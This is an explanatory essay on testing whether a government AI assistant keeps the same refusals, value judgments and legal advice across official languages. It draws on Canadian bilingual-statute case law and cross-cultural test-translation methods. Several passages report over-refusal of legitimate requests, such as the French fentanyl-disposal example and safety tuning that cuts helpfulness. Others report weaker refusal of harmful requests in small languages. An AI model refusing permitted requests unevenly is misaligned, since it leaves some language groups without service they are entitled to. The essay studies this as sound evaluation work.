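# Testing whether an AI model keeps the same values across a jurisdiction's official languages

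## What does it mean for a model to keep the same values in every official language?

An official language is one in which the law entitles people to deal with the state, or in which the state must publish its laws. Some governments with more than one official language are trying out public assistants built on language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a question. Testing such a model for consistent values means giving it the same requests in each official language and comparing what it does.

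Suppose two residents of Ottawa each find a box of fentanyl patches in a dead parent's bathroom cabinet and ask a government assistant how to dispose of them. Their requests are identical except that one is in English and the other is in French. The assistant answers the English request by saying that a pharmacy will take the patches back, but answers the French one by saying that it cannot help with questions about controlled drugs.

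The case is hypothetical, but this kind of assistant exists. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), a federal web team, ran three public trials of a service called AI Answers between June 2025 and January 2026, using the model GPT-4.1. The Government of Canada's *Guidance for the design of AI help applications on Canada.ca* gives the 2026–27 fiscal year as the expected launch. In the last trial, experts and an automatic grader checked 1,155 answers and found 96.9% of the English ones accurate and 96.1% of the French ones. After the first trial, the Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025) reported that expert reviewers had found no harmful responses, but it did not break this result down by language. The team also published no refusal rates by language, so these figures don't show whether the service refuses French speakers more often.

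Some questions also go unanswered for reasons unrelated to the model. The AI Answers team cut the maximum length of a question from 400 characters to 260, because long questions were often confusing or contained attempts to manipulate the system. French usually takes more characters than English to say the same thing, so such a limit probably restricts French speakers slightly more.

### Values as behaviour

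"Values" here means three kinds of observable behaviour: refusals, value judgments and legal advice. A refusal is a response in which the model declines the user's request. Refusing a legitimate request, such as the one about the patches, is an over-refusal. A value judgment is an answer about what is good, right or preferable rather than about the facts, such as whether the government ought to fund supervised drug-consumption sites. Legal advice is an answer about what the law allows or requires people to do, such as whether the heir may keep the patches or carry them across a border.

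Legal advice belongs on this list because much of it is judgment about what to do, although a false statement of the law is an error of fact. A model can state the rules on unemployment benefits correctly in both languages and still encourage an English speaker to appeal a decision and a French speaker to accept it. How strongly to warn someone and when to refer them to a lawyer are also judgments.

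Keeping the same values here concerns the model's answers and involves no claim about its inner convictions. The resident who got no answer about the patches is no better off if the model "really" wanted to help, and the government has to account for the answer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also focuses on what can be observed when it studies the values Claude expresses in real conversations. In later work, Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations, spread evenly over three models and 20 languages, and had a Claude model mark each of 339 values as present or absent. The Decoder, a news site, noted that the four dimensions Anthropic drew from these marks captured only about 15% of the variation left after controls for task, topic and the user's own values. A government faces a further difficulty because people who write in French and people who write in English ask different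 things. A tester can remove this difficulty with a paired prompt, writing one request in two or more languages and comparing the model's answers item by item.

### Why training does not settle the matter

In pretraining, the first of two broad steps in building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the web. An April 2025 count by W3Techs (2026), which surveys web technology, put English on 49.2% of websites and French on 4.5%. These figures don't measure any model's training text, and developers can change the mix. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an open Swiss model whose training collection covers 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. Whatever the mix, different people wrote the French and English documents, often in different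 countries and about different laws, so predicting both well does not require the model to give the same answer in both languages.

The next step is tuning. Developers train the model on examples of good replies, then train it towards the replies that people, or another model used in their place, rate more highly. Much of a model's helpfulness and most of its refusals come from this step.

Training a model on examples in a language does not necessarily teach it values in that language. Hernández-Cano and colleagues added 46,923 tuning examples for Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's national languages. The examples they describe are dictionary entries, translated sentences and exercises in telling the regional varieties apart. These teach vocabulary and grammar but not when to refuse a request. The guidance on values came from elsewhere, in part from a charter of eleven articles that a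 judge model (a language model that grades another model's responses) applied to answers on controversial topics. A tester has to find out whether that guidance carries over to Romansh.

Experiments suggest that what a model learns in one language carries over to others to a large extent, but unevenly. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) retrained two Llama 3.1 models to refuse harmful requests after other developers had removed their refusals. One version of the training used 2,889 examples, all in English. The researchers tested the models on 1,400 harmful prompts in each of 12 European languages. Before training, the larger model gave harmful answers to 81% of the prompts in English, 55% in French and 73% in Slovenian. After the English-only training, the rates were close to zero in English and 0.36% in French, but still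 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak.

Training on all 12 languages brought the rate of harmful answers below 1.5% in every language. But that run also used twelve times as many examples, so the improvement may not be due entirely to language coverage. With the smaller model, the English-only version did slightly better on average than the twelve-language one (2.5% harmful answers against 3.5%), which is a reason not to draw a simple rule from these results.

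Tuning can also make a model less helpful on harmless questions, again to a degree that depends on the language. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) trained two copies of a small Qwen3 model on the same multilingual instructions, then trained one on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary ones. A judge model compared their answers to questions that sound dangerous but are not. It picked the copy without safety training as more helpful 57.9% of the time in English, against an average of 41.6% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. Safety training therefore reduced helpfulness mainly in English, the language of the safety examples.

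Yoon and colleagues found the reverse in two larger released models, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, where speakers of other languages lost more than English speakers. They did not test French. Still, if the direction can change between models from the same developer, as it did between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, a government will struggle to predict which of its language groups will get the worse service.

### One state, several languages

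Jurisdictions differ considerably in what they guarantee for each official language. In Canada's federal government, English and French have equal status. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *The Official Languages Act and you* (2008) describes a right to communicate with federal institutions and receive their services in either language. This right is limited in practice. When the Secretariat last revised that page, in 2015, about a third of nearly 11,700 federal offices had to serve the public in both languages. Canadian federal statutes also follow the rule of equal authenticity, under which the English and French versions of a law are equally authoritative and neither is treated as a translation of the other.

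Switzerland has four national languages of very unequal size. Romansh has about 60,000 speakers and six main written varieties, so a tester must choose which one to use. Under Article 70 of the Swiss constitution, German, French and Italian are official languages of the federal state without restriction, while Romansh is official only for dealings with people who speak it.

The Northwest Territories, in northern Canada, has eleven official languages: English, French and nine Indigenous languages, among them Gwich'in, Inuktitut and Tłı̨chǫ. An independent Official Languages Commissioner watches over the rights and status of each. The commissioner's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) includes a case about access to Tłı̨chǫ interpretation in court so that a person could follow the proceedings and understand the conditions.

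Models look weakest in small languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that the average refusal rate for harmful requests, across several model families, falls from 87.9% in languages with plenty of digital text to 78.9% in a middle group and 43.9% in languages with little. If Gwich'in or Romansh follows that pattern, models would refuse harmful requests less often in that language than in English, leaving its speakers with less protection from harmful answers.

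In some other jurisdictions, one language version of the law prevails. Ireland's constitution gives the Irish text priority when the Irish and English texts of a law conflict. This makes legal answers easier to mark, because a tester knows which text governs. But models have far less material to learn from in Irish than in English.

All of these places set a stricter standard than researchers use when they compare countries. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) tests whether a model preserves cultural diversity by comparing its moral judgments in several languages with answers from the World Values Survey, which polls people's attitudes in many countries. A model that judges tax evasion differently in Italian and in Japanese might do well on that test, since Italians and Japanese may differ about it too.

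That defence is much weaker within one state. Before a Swiss popular vote, as *Voting Booklet Bias* (2023) describes, the government issues a booklet in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and all voters then decide the same question. An assistant that leaned towards yes in French and no in German would push two parts of one electorate in opposite directions. Researchers can use official texts like these booklets as ready-made paired prompts. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) draws on 48 federal votes with information texts in all four languages.

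French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss often vote differently, but a model that mirrors each group's views can still fail the person asking. That person may well disagree with the majority of their language group, and came to the state for information, not for their neighbours' opinion. Language is also a poor guide to a person's circumstances. An English speaker in Montreal lives under Quebec's civil law, and a French speaker in Moncton lives under New Brunswick's common law. If the two should get different answers, it is because they live in different provinces, so a fair test states the province in both versions of the question.

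### Values, fluency and accuracy

A model can treat two language groups unequally even when its values are the same in both languages. The assistant might answer the French question about the patches in stiff, ungrammatical French and still send the resident to the pharmacy. This is a failure of fluency, and it can be severe. Yoon and colleagues had to drop Korean from their comparison of the two small models because the models' Korean was garbled. Krasnodębska and colleagues used harmless writing tasks in each language to score fluency separately from safety.

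Factual accuracy is also a separate matter. At a 2026 conference, Knowles, Azadi and colleagues presented *Évaluer et atténuer les différences de performance des GML*, which uses 104 paired questions in English and French about Canadian rules and safety. One asks when children in Ontario should receive a particular combined vaccine, and the right answer is at 2, 4, 6 and 18 months. A model that gives those ages in English and "2 years" in French has made a factual error, not shown a difference in values. Across three small models, the researchers counted 62 complete and error-free answers out of 312 in English and 39 out of 312 in French. Both totals are poor, and they are weak evidence about a service like AI Answers, which looks up government pages before it replies, but the gap between the languages was very similar across the three models.

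Accuracy scores can also hide refusals. In the scheme Knowles and colleagues used, a refusal falls under "incomplete, without error", the same category as a correct but partial answer. If a model declined far more often in French, the table would show only more incomplete answers. A fluency check would also miss a refusal written in flawless French.

In practice the three are hard to separate. A model that half understands a question in Romansh may decline it out of confusion, or may answer a dangerous one because it missed the danger, and either could look like a difference in values. To address this, Yoon and colleagues compare each model with a version of itself that lacks the safety tuning. Weakness in a language should affect both versions about equally, so the difference between them is mostly the effect of the tuning. The method requires access to the model's internal weights, which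 a government that rents a commercial model normally does not have. That government would have to use a cruder test, such as asking plainly harmless questions of similar difficulty in each language and seeing whether the gap is still there.

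## How do courts decide what a law means when its language versions differ?

The Civil Code of Lower Canada, which came into force in 1866 in what is now Quebec, contained a rule for cases where its English and French versions disagreed. Judges were to prefer the version closer to the older law if the disputed article restated that law, and the version closer to the article's purpose if it changed the law. Modern courts in bilingual countries use more elaborate methods, but they still have to find one rule in two binding texts.

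### Equal authenticity

When a law is published in two languages, one version may be only an official translation, without the force of law. Canada gave its English and French versions equal authority in stages. Section 133 of the Constitution Act, 1867 requires Parliament and the legislature of Quebec to print and publish their statutes in English and French. In 1979 the Supreme Court of Canada held that they must also enact the statutes in both languages. Since 1982, section 18 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms has made the two versions of federal statutes "equally authoritative". New Brunswick has the same guarantee, and the Supreme Court recognised the rule for Manitoba in 1985.

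Under this rule, English and French speakers should each be able to read the law in their own language and rely on it. Sullivan, in *Some Problems with the Shared Meaning Rule* (2010), calls this linguistic security, meaning that the state has to be bilingual so that individuals can live in one language. She separates it from linguistic equality, which requires only that neither language automatically takes precedence. A court can respect equality by choosing between two versions on grounds unrelated to language, but people who relied on the rejected version will still have misunderstood the law through no fault of their own.

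The rule means that lawyers have to read both language versions of a law. According to Côté (2004), in *Bilingual Interpretation of Enactments in Canada*, the two versions are best seen as a single bilingual text, so someone who reads only the English has read only half of it. Whether the courts' methods can also settle a conflict between a chatbot's answers in two languages is a separate question, because no legislature enacts those answers.

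### Co-drafting and translation

Many differences between versions come from the way governments write bilingual laws. Canada's federal government, New Brunswick and Hong Kong use co-drafting, which Salembier, then a lawyer in the federal Department of Justice, describes in *Rethinking the Interpretation of Bilingual Legislation* (2003–04). Two drafters, one working in English and one in French, take instructions from officials who know the subject, and each writes a version, so neither is a translation of the other. At the federal level, language specialists called jurilinguists then compare the two. When Salembier wrote, Ontario, Quebec, Manitoba, Ireland and South Africa drafted laws in one language and had translators produce the other version.

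Co-drafting treats both languages equally from the start, but it does not prevent mistakes. Officials mostly give their instructions in one language, so one of the drafters is probably working from a second language. A late change may reach only one version. Salembier imagines a law that bans driving a "vehicle" in a park in English and a "véhicule à moteur" (motor vehicle) in French. Perhaps the officials wanted to ban only motor vehicles, and the English drafter wrote too broad a ban. Or perhaps they wanted to ban all vehicles, including bicycles, and the French drafter was thinking of cars. Nothing in the two texts shows which happened.

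### The shared meaning rule

Canadian courts handle such cases with the shared meaning rule. They look for the meaning common to both versions, then check it against what the legislature intended. The leading statement is in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Daoust* (2004), which adopted a method from Côté's textbook. A judge proceeds as follows:

1. Read both versions of the provision and see whether they differ. If they do not, the rule has no further use.
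2. If they do, classify the difference. One version may be ambiguous while the other is clear. Both may be clear, but one broader than the other. Or the two may conflict outright.
3. Find the common meaning. If only one version is ambiguous, the common meaning is that of the clear version. If one is broader, it is normally that of the narrower version. If the two conflict outright, there is no common meaning, and the judge relies on the ordinary rules of interpretation alone.
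4. Check the common meaning against the legislature's intent, using the provision's context, purpose and history. If it does not fit, reject it.

Salembier's survey of older decisions includes an example of each kind of difference.

| Difference | English text | French text | What the court did |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version ambiguous | "any instrument for house-breaking" (made for it, or merely usable for it?) | "un instrument pouvant servir aux effractions de maisons" (capable of being used for it) | Adopted the clear French meaning (*Tupper*, 1967) |
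| One version broader | Tax deduction for property "disposed of" (transferred or destroyed) | "aliéné" (transferred only) | Adopted the broader English meaning, because the French text of the Act used its terms inconsistently (*Compagnie Immobilière BCN*, 1979) |
| Outright conflict | A prisoner's earlier remission "shall be credited" | "peut bénéficier" (may be credited) | Adopted the French, because the English clashed with the Parole Act (*Zong*, 1975) |

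In the tax case the common meaning was the narrow one, "transferred", and the court rejected it. Step 4 exists for cases like this.

### R. v. Daoust: a missing phrase

In December 1997, police in Quebec City were investigating second-hand dealers. An undercover officer went four times to a pawn shop owned by Claude Daoust and managed by Eric Bois, bringing video recorders, telephones and an alarm clock. He described the goods as "hot", though they were not stolen. The two men paid him $60 in all, and prosecutors charged them with laundering the proceeds of crime.

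The offence, in section 462.31 of the Criminal Code, was to do any of a list of acts with intent to conceal or convert criminal property. The English list ended with a catch-all covering anyone who "disposes of or otherwise deals with" the property. The French list contained the same acts, down to "modifie ou aliène" (alters or disposes of), but had no equivalent of "otherwise deals with". Buying goods from a thief is certainly a way of dealing with them, but it is much less clear that buying counts as any of the other acts on the list.

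The first three steps are easy to apply here. The versions differ, and neither is ambiguous. The English version covers everything on the French list and more, so the common meaning is the French list.

At the fourth step, Justice Michel Bastarache, writing for a unanimous Court, accepted from the provision's history that Parliament had meant to forbid every kind of dealing and had left the phrase out of the French by mistake. That should have defeated the common meaning, but Bastarache applied the French text anyway. In his view, a court may not use legislative history to rewrite a clearly drafted statute, and an accused person must be able to learn the limits of their liability by reading the law in either language.

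The prosecution had charged the men with transferring possession of the goods. The Court held that handing goods over counts as transferring possession, but receiving them does not. Daoust and Bois had therefore committed none of the acts listed in the French text, and their acquittals stood. Parliament has since added a catch-all phrase to that text.

### Schreiber: "personal or bodily injury"

Two years before *Daoust*, the rule had worked against an individual in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Schreiber v. Can. (A.G.)* (2002). Karlheinz Schreiber, a Canadian citizen, had spent eight days in prison after Germany asked Canada to extradite him for tax evasion and other offences. He sued Germany in Ontario for mental distress, loss of liberty and damage to his reputation.

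Canadian courts normally cannot hear claims against foreign states. Section 6(a) of the State Immunity Act makes an exception for "any death or personal injury" that occurs in Canada, and the French version covers "décès ou dommages corporels".

*The Interpretation of Bijural or Harmonized Federal Legislation* (Grenon, 2005) explains Justice Louis LeBel's reasoning. "Personal injury" can include non-physical harm, but "dommages corporels" requires some interference with the body. The French version was therefore clearer and narrower, and it supplied the common meaning. LeBel also found that this meaning was consistent with the international law of state immunity. Distress would count only where it was linked to a physical injury, so Schreiber's claim failed.

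Schreiber also argued from a 2001 amendment, in which Parliament changed the English text to "personal or bodily injury". He said the new words would be pointless if "personal" meant no more than "bodily". The Court rejected this argument because the amendment belonged to a statute that updated the vocabulary of federal law to match Quebec's civil law, without creating new rights. The statute's drafters often put the common-law term and the civil-law term side by side, and they added "bodily injury", the civil-law term, for people who read Quebec law in English.

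Grenon agrees with the outcome but not the reasoning. The same statute added two sections to the federal Interpretation Act for laws that depend on provincial private law, such as the law of property or injury. Unless the law provides otherwise, a court gives such a provision its civil-law meaning in Quebec and its common-law meaning elsewhere. Schreiber had sued in Ontario, so in Grenon's view the Court should have asked what both language versions meant in the common law. On this approach, a federal provision can lawfully have two meanings in Canada, but which one applies depends on the province rather than the reader's language.

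### Does the common meaning show what the legislature wanted?

Salembier thinks it usually does not, and he uses the vehicle in the park example to explain why. Suppose officials who end up with one broad text and one narrow text wanted the broad rule half the time and the narrow rule the other half. A court that always picks the narrow version would then be right half the time, which is no better than chance.

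He also checked court decisions. In 25 decisions where one version was broader, courts adopted the broader meaning 13 times and the narrower one 10 times. In the other two, they read an exception narrowly, which gave the law a wider reach. Judges who mentioned the shared meaning rule in these cases rejected it more often than they applied it. In another 38 decisions, where one version was vague or ambiguous, courts gave clarity as a reason for their choice 21 times and relied on the shared meaning rule only 5 times.

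For that second group, Salembier accepts that the common meaning is right more often than not, but he calls this a coincidence. A good drafter who receives vague instructions asks what they mean, so the clearer text is more likely to be accurate. He would have courts presume in favour of the clearer text where there is one, and otherwise treat the two versions like a single statute with a drafting error.

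His argument has weak points. He assumes the even odds, and he concedes that he has no data on whether drafters tend to err in one direction. His sample consists of cases cited in books on interpretation, and those cases may not be typical. The rule also survived, although his subtitle announced its "demise". *Daoust* became the leading authority, and the Supreme Court was still citing it in 2022.

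Sullivan answers part of the objection by defending the rule on grounds of fairness instead of probability. In the house-breaking case, French readers had a clear text and no reason to doubt it, while English readers could see that theirs was ambiguous and that they should check the French version. Adopting the common meaning required some effort from English readers, but rejecting it would have meant that the French text misled its readers.

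But Sullivan thinks this defence fails when both versions are clear. Canada once put a tariff on imported "lobster" in English and "homard" in French. She assumes for the sake of argument that the English word plainly covers lobsters with or without claws and the French word only those with claws. If a court picks the narrow meaning, English-speaking fishers who invested in clawless lobsters lose the protection they had under the English version. If it picks the broad one, French-speaking fishers who avoided clawless lobsters have missed an opportunity. Either way, someone is misled, even though the narrow meaning fits inside the broad one. Sullivan would treat such pairs as conflicts, without presuming in favour of either version. Bastarache himself described the two texts in *Daoust* as "irreconcilable", which lends her view some support.

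Supporters of the rule also connect it with respect for both languages. *The Law of Bilingual Interpretation* (2008), which Bastarache wrote with several colleagues, bases it largely on linguistic equality and the protection of minorities. Sullivan replies that any method treats the languages equally if it does not automatically favour one of them. Either the English or the French text may be the narrower one, so preferring the narrower text treats the languages no more equally than preferring the broader one.

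The book answers critics who say that judges will stop looking once they have found a common meaning. It says the common meaning creates only a presumption, which strong evidence of a different intent will overcome. Sullivan calls this a fair response, strictly speaking, but points out that a presumption tends to decide the case whenever the other evidence is weak. *Daoust* is an awkward example for the book because the court adopted the narrow meaning despite strong evidence of a different intent.

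Sullivan nevertheless thinks that *Daoust* was rightly decided. The state cannot publish a narrow criminal law in French and then punish someone who may have relied on it. Where the two versions clearly differ, the state has made a mistake and should normally bear the consequences. That favours the narrow version of a criminal offence and the broad version of a law that grants a benefit. This seems the better account because it explains why the Court disregarded an intention it had itself identified.

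Others seem to agree. Côté wrote in 2002, before the Court relied on his textbook, that there is no rational ground for preferring the narrower version. In *Khosa* (2009), the English text provided that the Federal Court "may grant relief", while the French "sont prises" (are taken) appeared to leave it no choice. The majority of the Supreme Court found neither version ambiguous, went directly to context and purpose, and concluded that the Federal Court had discretion. A witness before a parliamentary committee in June 2024, quoted on openparliament.ca (2024), said that the version more favourable to the accused prevails, "but only in criminal law". However, courts have also cited *Daoust* for the narrower meaning outside criminal law, for instance in an immigration case.

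### How other legal systems choose

Hong Kong enacted many of its older laws in English alone. The government later had them translated and declared the Chinese texts authentic too. Salembier reports that Hong Kong's Department of Justice recommends looking to the original English when the versions of such a law differ. This makes sense as a way to find the source of the error, since a mismatch that appeared with the translation is probably the translator's mistake.

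Salembier argues against generally giving the original text priority, because a translator may have been able to check the meaning with the responsible officials, and legislators had both versions in front of them when they voted. The second reason does not apply to Hong Kong's older laws, which had no Chinese text when legislators voted. A stronger objection for those laws is that always following the English would make the Chinese text authentic in name only.

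Hong Kong's interpretation ordinance also requires the court, when the ordinary rules cannot resolve a difference, to adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the law's purpose. This wording closely follows Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Article 33 gives each authentic text of a treaty equal authority unless the parties have agreed that one prevails, and readers presume that the terms mean the same in all of them.

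The International Court of Justice used Article 33 in *LaGrand* (2001), after the United States executed a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, despite the Court's order to delay the execution. Whether such orders were binding depended on the Court's Statute, which refers in English to measures that "ought to be taken" and in French to measures that "doivent être prises" (must be taken). The judges held that the orders were binding because their purpose was to stop a party from destroying the rights in dispute before judgment. A preference for the weaker obligation might well have led to the opposite result. In the 1924 *Mavrommatis* case, an earlier world court had chosen the narrower meaning that both language versions supported, but the lawyers who prepared Article 33 declined to make that a general rule.

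The European Union has 24 official languages, so if its courts always preferred the narrowest text, a mistake in any one version could change the law for everyone. The EU's Court of Justice instead compares the versions and interprets the law according to its purpose. *Stauder* (1969) concerned a scheme that supplied cheap butter to people on welfare. Two of the four language versions, including the German one, required buyers to show a coupon bearing their name. The others only required the coupon to refer to the person in some way. A man in the German city of Ulm objected to giving his name. The Court chose the least burdensome reading that would still make the scheme work, which did not require buyers to give their names.

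In *CILFIT* (1982), the EU Court of Justice made comparing language versions a general duty. All versions are equally authentic, so interpreting a provision involves comparing them and considering its context and objectives. The Court does not simply adopt the meaning that most versions support. In *EMU Tabac* (1998), the parties challenging British tobacco duties wanted it to disregard the Danish and Greek versions, but it refused, holding that a version's weight does not depend on how many people speak the language. Comparing 24 versions is a lot to ask of a national judge, and in *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021) the Court accepted that judges need not examine every version, though they must take account of any differences they know about.

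In Switzerland the German, French and Italian texts of federal laws are equally binding, while Romansh translations are not. When the binding texts differ, the Federal Supreme Court considers wording, history, context and purpose together and follows the version that best expresses the point of the provision. It has no standing preference for the narrower text or for the meaning the versions share. To prevent such differences, a parliamentary drafting committee with a section for each of the three languages checks that the versions match before the final vote on a law.

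None of this is necessary where one version prevails. In South Africa, according to Salembier, the version that the president signed prevails. In Ireland, the Irish text has priority, and a well-known mismatch in the constitution concerns the minimum age for president. The English text requires a candidate to have "reached his thirty-fifth year", which literally happens on the 34th birthday. The Irish text requires the candidate to have completed 35 years, so the minimum age is 35. The priority rule gives a quick and certain answer, but most Irish citizens read the constitution in English, and they cannot rely on that text on this point.

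### Whether anyone compares the versions

All of these methods except the last depend on somebody noticing the difference. Côté doubts that Canadian lawyers usually do. He knew of no empirical research on the question, but his impression from some 40 years in the law, mostly in Montreal, was that in most cases lawyers pick one version and never look at the other. As a rough indication of why, he looked at 1,054 members of a Canadian legal institute, more than half of them judges. Of those who gave French as their language, 63% were bilingual, compared with 6% of those who gave English.

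Even the Supreme Court has missed differences between language versions. In a leading 1979 administrative law case, it found a New Brunswick statute so ambiguous that at least four readings were possible. Côté was preparing a lecture in French on the decision when he realised that the French text of the statute was perfectly clear, which apparently nobody involved in the case had noticed.

In *R. v. Mac* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the offence of possessing materials "adapted" for forgery, which could mean either altered for that purpose or merely suitable for it. The lower courts had not considered the French version, so the Supreme Court rescheduled the hearing to let the parties address it. It then held that the French word, "adapté", clearly meant "suitable" and that this resolved the ambiguity. Salembier, however, looked the word up in a bilingual dictionary and found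 both meanings. Since 2002, the Court's rules have required the parties to reproduce both versions of any bilingual law they rely on.

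## How do test makers check that a translated question is the same question?

A court has to make sense of both versions of a statute, however badly they match. Test makers can instead rewrite or discard a question whose versions differ, but the hard part is noticing the difference in time.

A tester might translate the English request "How do I dispose of my father's fentanyl patches?" as "Comment disposer des timbres de fentanyl de mon père ?" Many people in Quebec would understand this as intended, but in standard French "disposer de" means to have something at one's disposal, so the sentence asks how to make use of the patches. If a model answers the English request and refuses the French one, the tester will mistake a bad translation for a difference in values.

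Psychologists and educational testers have worked on this problem for decades because they compare people who take the same test in different languages. Their translation procedures work for language models with little change, but their statistical methods are harder to apply.

### Construct, method and item bias

*Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Assessment* (van de Vijver and Tanzer, 1997) defines bias as a difference in scores that does not correspond to a difference in what the test is meant to measure. It divides bias into three types: construct, method and item.

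Construct bias occurs when the concept itself differs between the groups. Their example is filial piety, or being a good son or daughter. In Chinese societies this includes being ready to support one's elderly parents financially, which has little to do with the Western idea. A questionnaire built on either idea will misdescribe people who hold the other. A Canadian tester could make the same mistake by measuring support for "secularism" in English and "laïcité" in French. The French word often covers rules on what public employees may wear, and the English one often doesn't, so the two scores could measure support for different policies.

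Method bias comes from how people or models are tested. In one experiment, Scottish children did better than Zambian children at sorting photographs of animals and vehicles, but not at sorting miniature models of the same things, probably because the Zambian children were less used to photographs. Rating scales can have a similar effect. In another study, Hispanic respondents chose the ends of a five-point scale more often than white Americans did, but not the ends of a ten-point scale. Someone testing a language model would risk method bias by translating the questions into French but leaving the assistant's background instructions in English, since only the French test would then mix two languages.

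Item bias affects a single question. For example, pupils in central Europe find it easier to name the capital of Poland than Australian pupils who know just as much geography. *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* (He and van de Vijver, 2012) mentions a questionnaire statement about checking one's car before a long trip, which does not apply to most students in developing countries. The mistranslated question about the patches is another example.

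Whether a test is biased depends on which groups it is used to compare. The same questionnaire may work well for comparing Germans with Danes but badly for comparing Germans with Japanese. A government that has checked its prompts in English and French therefore has to check them again before using them in Inuktitut.

### Translating the questions

Before translation begins, test makers have to decide how closely the versions must match. He and van de Vijver distinguish close translation, partial rewriting to suit local conditions, and writing a new test for each group. More rewriting makes a test fit each group better but makes the scores harder to compare. Paired prompts need close translation because the comparison is item by item.

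Test makers can also develop all the versions together and keep only the questions that work in every language. Psychologists call this decentering. It resembles the co-drafting of bilingual statutes, except that test makers can drop anything they cannot match.

The best-known check on a finished translation is back-translation. One translator translates the question into French, another translates the French back into English without seeing the original, and the tester compares the two English texts. This catches omissions and plain mistakes, and a tester who reads only English can use it.

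But back-translation can miss a change in the question. Van de Vijver and Tanzer repeat an example from the test specialist Ronald Hambleton, in which pupils must say where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live. The Swedish version used "swimming feet", which gives the answer away. A translator going back into English would naturally write "webbed feet", so comparing the two English versions would show nothing wrong. The same could happen with the French question about the patches, because a translator from Quebec might well recognise what the writer meant and put "dispose of" again.

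For reasons like this, the cross-cultural survey guidelines published by the University of Michigan no longer recommend back-translation. They advise team translation, using a model known as TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). As Behr and colleagues (2020) explain in *Documenting Survey Translation*, two translators first work independently, then go over their drafts with a reviewer, and an adjudicator decides when the text is ready. The team tests the result on speakers of the language and records its decisions.

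The team finds many problems by comparing the two independent drafts. If one translator writes "disposer de" and the other "me débarrasser de" (get rid of), the team has to discuss what the question means. The pretest then catches problems that the team overlooked because its members already knew the intended meaning. The method can still miss an error that everyone shares. It also requires several qualified people, who may be very hard to find for a language like Gwich'in.

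The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issues PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds, in two source languages, English and French. It recommends that each country translate both, then reconcile the two translations into one national version. cApStAn (2019), a company that checks translations for such tests, lists several benefits, including two standards for judging a translation and early warning of problems. Comparing the sources also shows how much freedom a translator has, because a detail that differs between the English and French is probably not essential to the question.

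This second source is not fully independent. *Les problèmes de traduction dans le PISA* (2018) points out that most of the French source texts are translations from English, and that some of the English texts are translations too. Arffman's review of research on international school tests also found inadequate revision, translators without the right skills and a lack of time.

One remedy is to adjust the original wording before translation starts. The OECD's *PISA-D Strand C Technical Report*, on a version of PISA for developing countries, describes doing this for new English questionnaire items through a "translatability assessment". A government could copy this step cheaply. "Dispose of" is an obvious candidate for replacement, since Canadian courts had to compare it with "aliéné" in a tax statute.

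The International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) contains 18 guidelines, which cover translation as part of a wider process. Three deal with conditions to meet before starting, five with developing the test, four with confirming that the versions are equivalent, and six with administration, scoring and documentation. A government that only pays for a careful translation has followed at most the first eight.

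### What the scores allow one to compare

The confirmation stage relies on data from people who have taken the test. A test has measurement invariance if its scores mean the same thing in every group or language. Psychologists usually examine this with a simple model of how a person answers a question:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the answer, η is the trait the test is meant to measure, such as support for redistribution, and λ is how strongly the answer depends on that trait. τ is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and ε is noise. Researchers fit the model in each language and test how much of it they can hold equal across languages.

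| Level of invariance | What is the same in each language | What one may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which trait | The general structure of the trait, but not scores |
| Metric | Also λ, the strength of each question | Differences and correlations found within each language |
| Scalar | Also τ, the starting point of each question | Average scores in one language with those in another |

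With metric invariance but not scalar invariance, a tester can compare changes in scores across languages but not the scores themselves. In the same way, a rise of five degrees is the same on a Celsius thermometer and a kelvin one, but the same room reads 20 on the first and 293 on the second. If the French wording of a statement about taxes is slightly milder, people with identical views will agree with it more readily in French. A tester could still compare how far a model moved after an update in each language, but could not conclude from a higher French score that the model is more favourable to taxes in French.

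A government that wants to know whether its assistant leans further left in one language is comparing averages, so it needs scalar invariance, the hardest kind to establish. Comparing refusal counts is simpler. If an assistant refuses 12 of 100 legitimate requests in English and 20 in French, eight more requests go unanswered in French, whatever trait might explain the refusals. The tester has to check that each pair of requests matches, but needs to establish invariance only when combining the answers into a score for a trait such as "caution".

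### Finding the faulty question

Even a well-translated test may contain a few questions that work differently in one language. Test makers look for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when two groups are matched on what the test measures, but one group finds a question harder or answers it differently. They often use a method that Mantel and Haenszel devised in 1959 for studies of disease. Holland and Thayer (1986) applied it to test questions in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*.

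Suppose 200 people take a test in English and 200 take it in French. The tester splits them by total score into a lower and a higher group, then looks at one question.

| Matched group | English, right | English, wrong | French, right | French, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scorers | 50 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Higher scorers | 80 | 20 | 70 | 30 |

Among the lower scorers, the odds of a right answer are 50 to 50 in English and 40 to 60 in French, so the English odds are 1.5 times as high. Among the higher scorers they are about 1.7 times as high. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines these into a common odds ratio. For each group, the tester multiplies the English right answers by the French wrong ones and divides by the number of people in the group, which is 200 here. The sum of the results goes on top of the fraction. The bottom is the same calculation with English wrong answers and French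 right ones:

(50 × 60 / 200 + 80 × 30 / 200) ÷ (50 × 40 / 200 + 20 × 70 / 200) = (15 + 12) ÷ (10 + 7) = 27/17 ≈ 1.59

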